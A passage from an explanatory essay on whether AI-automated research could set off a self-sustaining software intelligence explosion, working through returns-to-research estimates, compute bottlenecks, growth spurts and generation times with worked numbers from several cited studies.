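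time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1 the ratio is 1, which is Maxwell's steady case. The table applies the formula to ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain, with the length of the first doubling as the unit of time:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten | Total if the first takes a month |
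|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 0.04 | 3.3 | 3.3 months |
| 1 | the same | 1 | 10 | 10 months |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 512 | 1,023 | 85 years |

The formula assumes that doubling the researchers doubles the speed of research. In practice, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which makes both the acceleration and the slowdown milder. If doubling the researchers made research only 1.41 times as fast, ten doublings would take 5.2 units at *r* = 2 and 75 units at *r* = 0.5. The dividing line between acceleration and slowdown would still be *r* = 1.

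The length of the first doubling matters as much as *r* for the first few gains. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that can train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same chips. Eth and Davidson guess that such a workforce could cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took 30 days and *r* were 0.7, the next four would take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings would produce a 32-fold gain in 300 days, even though each took longer than the last.

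### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from history, before any AI takes over the work. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady exponential rates, then

*r* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

For example, if efficiency doubles every 8 months while the number of researchers doubles every 12 months, *r* is 12/8, or 1.5.

Epoch AI's researchers, among them Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, have made such estimates for several fields. For image recognition, they measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Eth and Davidson report most of these results. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists others, including two from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). The table's last column gives the time for ten doublings, calculated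 with the formula above, as a multiple of the time for the first.

| Field | Estimated by | *r* | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 |
| Image recognition | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 4.8 |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 |
| Image recognition | Davidson and Houlden (2025) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 |
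| Boolean satisfiability (SAT) | Epoch AI | 3.5 | not given | 2.5 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | Epoch AI | 1.6 | not given | 4.0 |
| Linear programming | Epoch AI | 1.1 | not given | 7.7 |
| Chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 |

A field can progress slowly and still have a high *r*. In Grace's survey, SAT solvers improved more slowly than integer programming solvers or chess engines, yet SAT has the highest *r* in the table. This is probably because research effort on SAT grew even more slowly than the solvers improved.

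Eth and Davidson conclude that *r* for AI software is probably above 1. They rely mainly on the image recognition estimate and on early Epoch AI work suggesting that *r* is at least as high for language models. They also argue that efficiency figures leave out part of the progress. A company can use a gain in training efficiency to train a larger model with new abilities, which may help a research team more than extra copies of the old one.

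The data are too poor to settle the question. Ho and Whitfill argue that flawed data and models are the main reason experts disagree so much. Estimates that measure research effort by counting researchers leave out the computing power used for experiments, which also grew quickly. If that computing power counts as effort and grew faster than the number of researchers, effort grew faster than these estimates assume and *r* is lower.

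The growth of efficiency is even less certain. Epoch AI's 2026 review found estimates of growth in training efficiency ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, according to figures cited by Tadepalli. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives an *r* between 0.1 and 6.6.

### The 15% threshold

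Eth and Davidson's formula applies once AI does all the research. AI now does only part of it, so doubling efficiency need not double the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues included this step in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is

returns to research × growth in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of growth in efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, meaning that algorithmic efficiency grows as fast as research inputs, because both had roughly tripled each year. They assumed that each natural-log unit of growth in efficiency adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same conversion that relates training computation to capability. Each point therefore requires research effort to grow by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, measured in natural logarithms.

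For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The condition would hold if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and at the threshold those points double the research effort, which is also the tipping point in Eth and Davidson's model.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet because studies when it was released hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had since reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and spreading a factor of four over 16 points gives 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, which is too little to sustain acceleration.

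The average of 9% a point is probably too high, because the survey likely overstated the gain and a fourfold gain in people's work raises total research effort by less than fourfold. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its overall pace from AI, and even a doubling over 16 points would average only 4.4% a point.

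But an average can hide a rising trend, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. They point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If, for example, the whole factor of four had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent return would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

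The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses for all of training, and research inputs triple, the returns to research are 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the estimated 9% would exceed. But research inputs have probably grown faster since companies began running so many coding models, which would raise the threshold again.

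Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using a company's spending to estimate the return per point. A company that divides its budget sensibly spends on each input in proportion to how much that input contributes. The return per point is then the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. Reaching a return of 0.15 would take half of the research budget if the measure is 0.3, and all of it if the measure is 0.15. No company publishes the share it spends on running AI researchers.

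### Research that needs more chips

AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the number of chips stays fixed, a growing number of AI researchers might have to wait for the same machines.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* states this objection with a formula that economists use for production:

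*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is research progress, *K* is computing power, *L* is research labour and *α* is the weight on computing power. The number *ρ* measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Suppose *α* is one half and a company increases its research labour 1,000-fold while its chips stay the same. With *ρ* = −1, the speed of progress doubles, which is the limit however much labour is added. With *ρ* = −0.2, progress becomes about 10 times faster, and the limit is 32 times. With *ρ* = 0.2, it becomes 96 times faster and there is no limit.

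Nobody has a reliable value for *ρ*. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips. Their results range from no substitution to easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson reply to the objection that better algorithms have reduced the computation that experiments need in the past. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train twice as many test models of a given quality on the same chips. That helps if small models are good enough for testing. But if each test has to use a fixed share of the computation in the largest training run, say 1%, and that run still fills the same chips, the company can run no more tests than before.

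Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to see which holds them back. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The gains may also depend on larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that gains independent of scale came to only about 9% a year, a figure Tadepalli includes among four estimates of progress. Used alone and compared with recent growth in staff, that rate would give an *r* of about 0.1, and each doubling would take around 500 times as long as the last. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because the growth rates come from different periods and researchers with fixed hardware would look for different improvements. But it shows how much the case for acceleration depends on gains that no one has yet demonstrated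 without larger runs.

In practice, hardware is unlikely to stay fixed. AI companies earn money from better systems and spend it on more chips and data, and their revenue has grown about threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can accelerate progress when the software loop alone is too weak to do so. But the economic loop is slower because building chips and data centres takes time.

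### Growth spurts

AI may also be much better at improving some algorithms than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total compute is the sum of what its two parts use, where AI can improve only one part. The result is a growth spurt, a temporary acceleration that ends when the other part uses most of the compute.

Suppose the part that AI can improve takes 90% of the computation, *r* for that part is 2, and research effort grows with the efficiency of the whole system. At first, a 10% improvement in the part makes the system nearly 9% more efficient, so progress on the part speeds up. By the time the part is nine times as efficient, the system is five times as efficient, and the part takes only half of the remaining computation. A further improvement then helps the system only about half as much as at first, which cancels the benefit of an *r* of 2, and progress on the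 part slows down from there. The system can never become more than ten times as efficient as at the start unless AI also learns to improve the other part.

Rapid gains can also end because little room for improvement is left, as when a kernel already runs at half of the chip's peak speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, such as in tuning the code that runs a finished model. Testing a new model design takes much longer.

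The AI evaluation organisation METR compared the cost of speed-ups found by an AI agent and by people in the NanoGPT contest. It estimated that people's speed-ups took about $2,500 of labour for each 1%. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run on one small program, so the point where the agent levelled off may not be typical.

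Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare this to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, and more hours add little. A taller picker would find more, so each new model could bring another spurt of gains. Whether the spurts add up to sustained acceleration depends on how much further each model can reach than the last, which a test of one model can't measure.

AI might get much better at optimising algorithms while improving little at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system could find by chance a method that helps with everything.

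### The time each round takes

In Yudkowsky's reactor example, *k* determined whether the reaction grew, but its speed depended on how long each generation of neutrons took. The reaction in the Chicago reactor doubled every two minutes, rather than faster, only because it needed a small share of neutrons that are released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give *k* = 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Maxwell objected that the comparison doesn't show how long a generation would be for an AI.

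*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) centres on generation time, which for an AI is the time needed to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work on the next improvement. In the simple model with *r* = 2, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 3.4 times as long as the first. Ord shows that this is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the first doubling takes six months, the fourth should take about two. A company whose training runs take three months can't keep to that schedule if every doubling requires a new run.

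Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. For example, if the growth rate of efficiency rises only with the logarithm of efficiency, progress keeps accelerating but efficiency stays finite. An AI's progress could therefore accelerate even if its generation time stopped it from following the steeper curve.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how a fixed delay limits the speed at which gains grow. He divides how much an improvement raises later research productivity by how much harder it makes the next improvement. Suppose an improvement would raise research productivity by 12%, three-quarters of that benefit survives testing and reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 6% harder. The ratio is 9% to 6%, or 1.5. Because this is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows with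 each round. If a round takes six months, that effect takes at least ten months to double, however many researchers work during the round.

Companies can shorten each round of improvement. Eth and Davidson suggest using better algorithms to speed up training, although a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten a run can't also use it to make the model more capable. Changing only the scaffold avoids a new training run but leaves the model unchanged.

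Fast progress doesn't prove that acceleration is self-sustaining, because a company that doubles its research budget will progress faster even with a Burtsev ratio below 1. A company whose ratio has just risen above 1 may see no change for some time. Companies also learn from one another, so two of them may sustain acceleration together when neither could alone. If an improvement has a ratio of 0.7 within each company and a further 0.4 through its effect on the other, the combined ratio is 1.1.

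### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

In the models so far, more research and better research are interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that if this were true, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model divides research into many tasks, all of which matter. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power.

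The share of tasks AI can do and its efficiency both have to improve quickly. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, people still have to do the other 10%. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, that limits research to about 370 times what people could do alone. If AI doesn't become more efficient, a company with 500 human researchers and chips that can do the work of 1,000 more never gets more than 1,500 researchers' worth of work, however many tasks AI learns to do.

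Each condition has its own returns to research, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divided efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by staff growth of about 2.4-fold and got 1.07. For capability, he used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. He estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the growth that came from more training computation, he got returns of 3.45.

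Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

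The capability figure looks too optimistic. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If each doubling cut the work that only people can do by 60%, that work would shrink by more than 90% a year. It would be odd for that to continue for several years without at least doubling the pace at a company like Anthropic. METR's tasks are probably easier to automate than much of AI research, which would leave people with more of the work than the model implies.

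Tadepalli therefore disagrees with Cunningham and colleagues about what acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues multiply their three quantities, so a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. With returns to research of 0.8, acceleration is still possible in their model if each point of capability raises research effort by 25%, since 0.8 × 0.25 × 6.5 = 1.3. In Tadepalli's model, an efficiency return of 0.8 rules out acceleration whatever happens to capability. The comparison isn't exact, because Cunningham and colleagues measure the efficiency of training, while Tadepalli means the efficiency of running models and counts better work on a task as a gain in efficiency.

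Ord describes models like Eth and Davidson's as efficiency explosions because they count only how many AI researchers the chips can run. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since an AI that can already do all the research could choose to become more intelligent whenever that helped more than reducing the compute it needs to run. His view and Tadepalli's apply to different stages. While people still do some of the tasks, those tasks can slow the rest of the research. Once AI can do them all, the capability condition no longer applies, and efficiency gains alone could sustain the acceleration if *r* is above 1 and there are enough chips for experiments.
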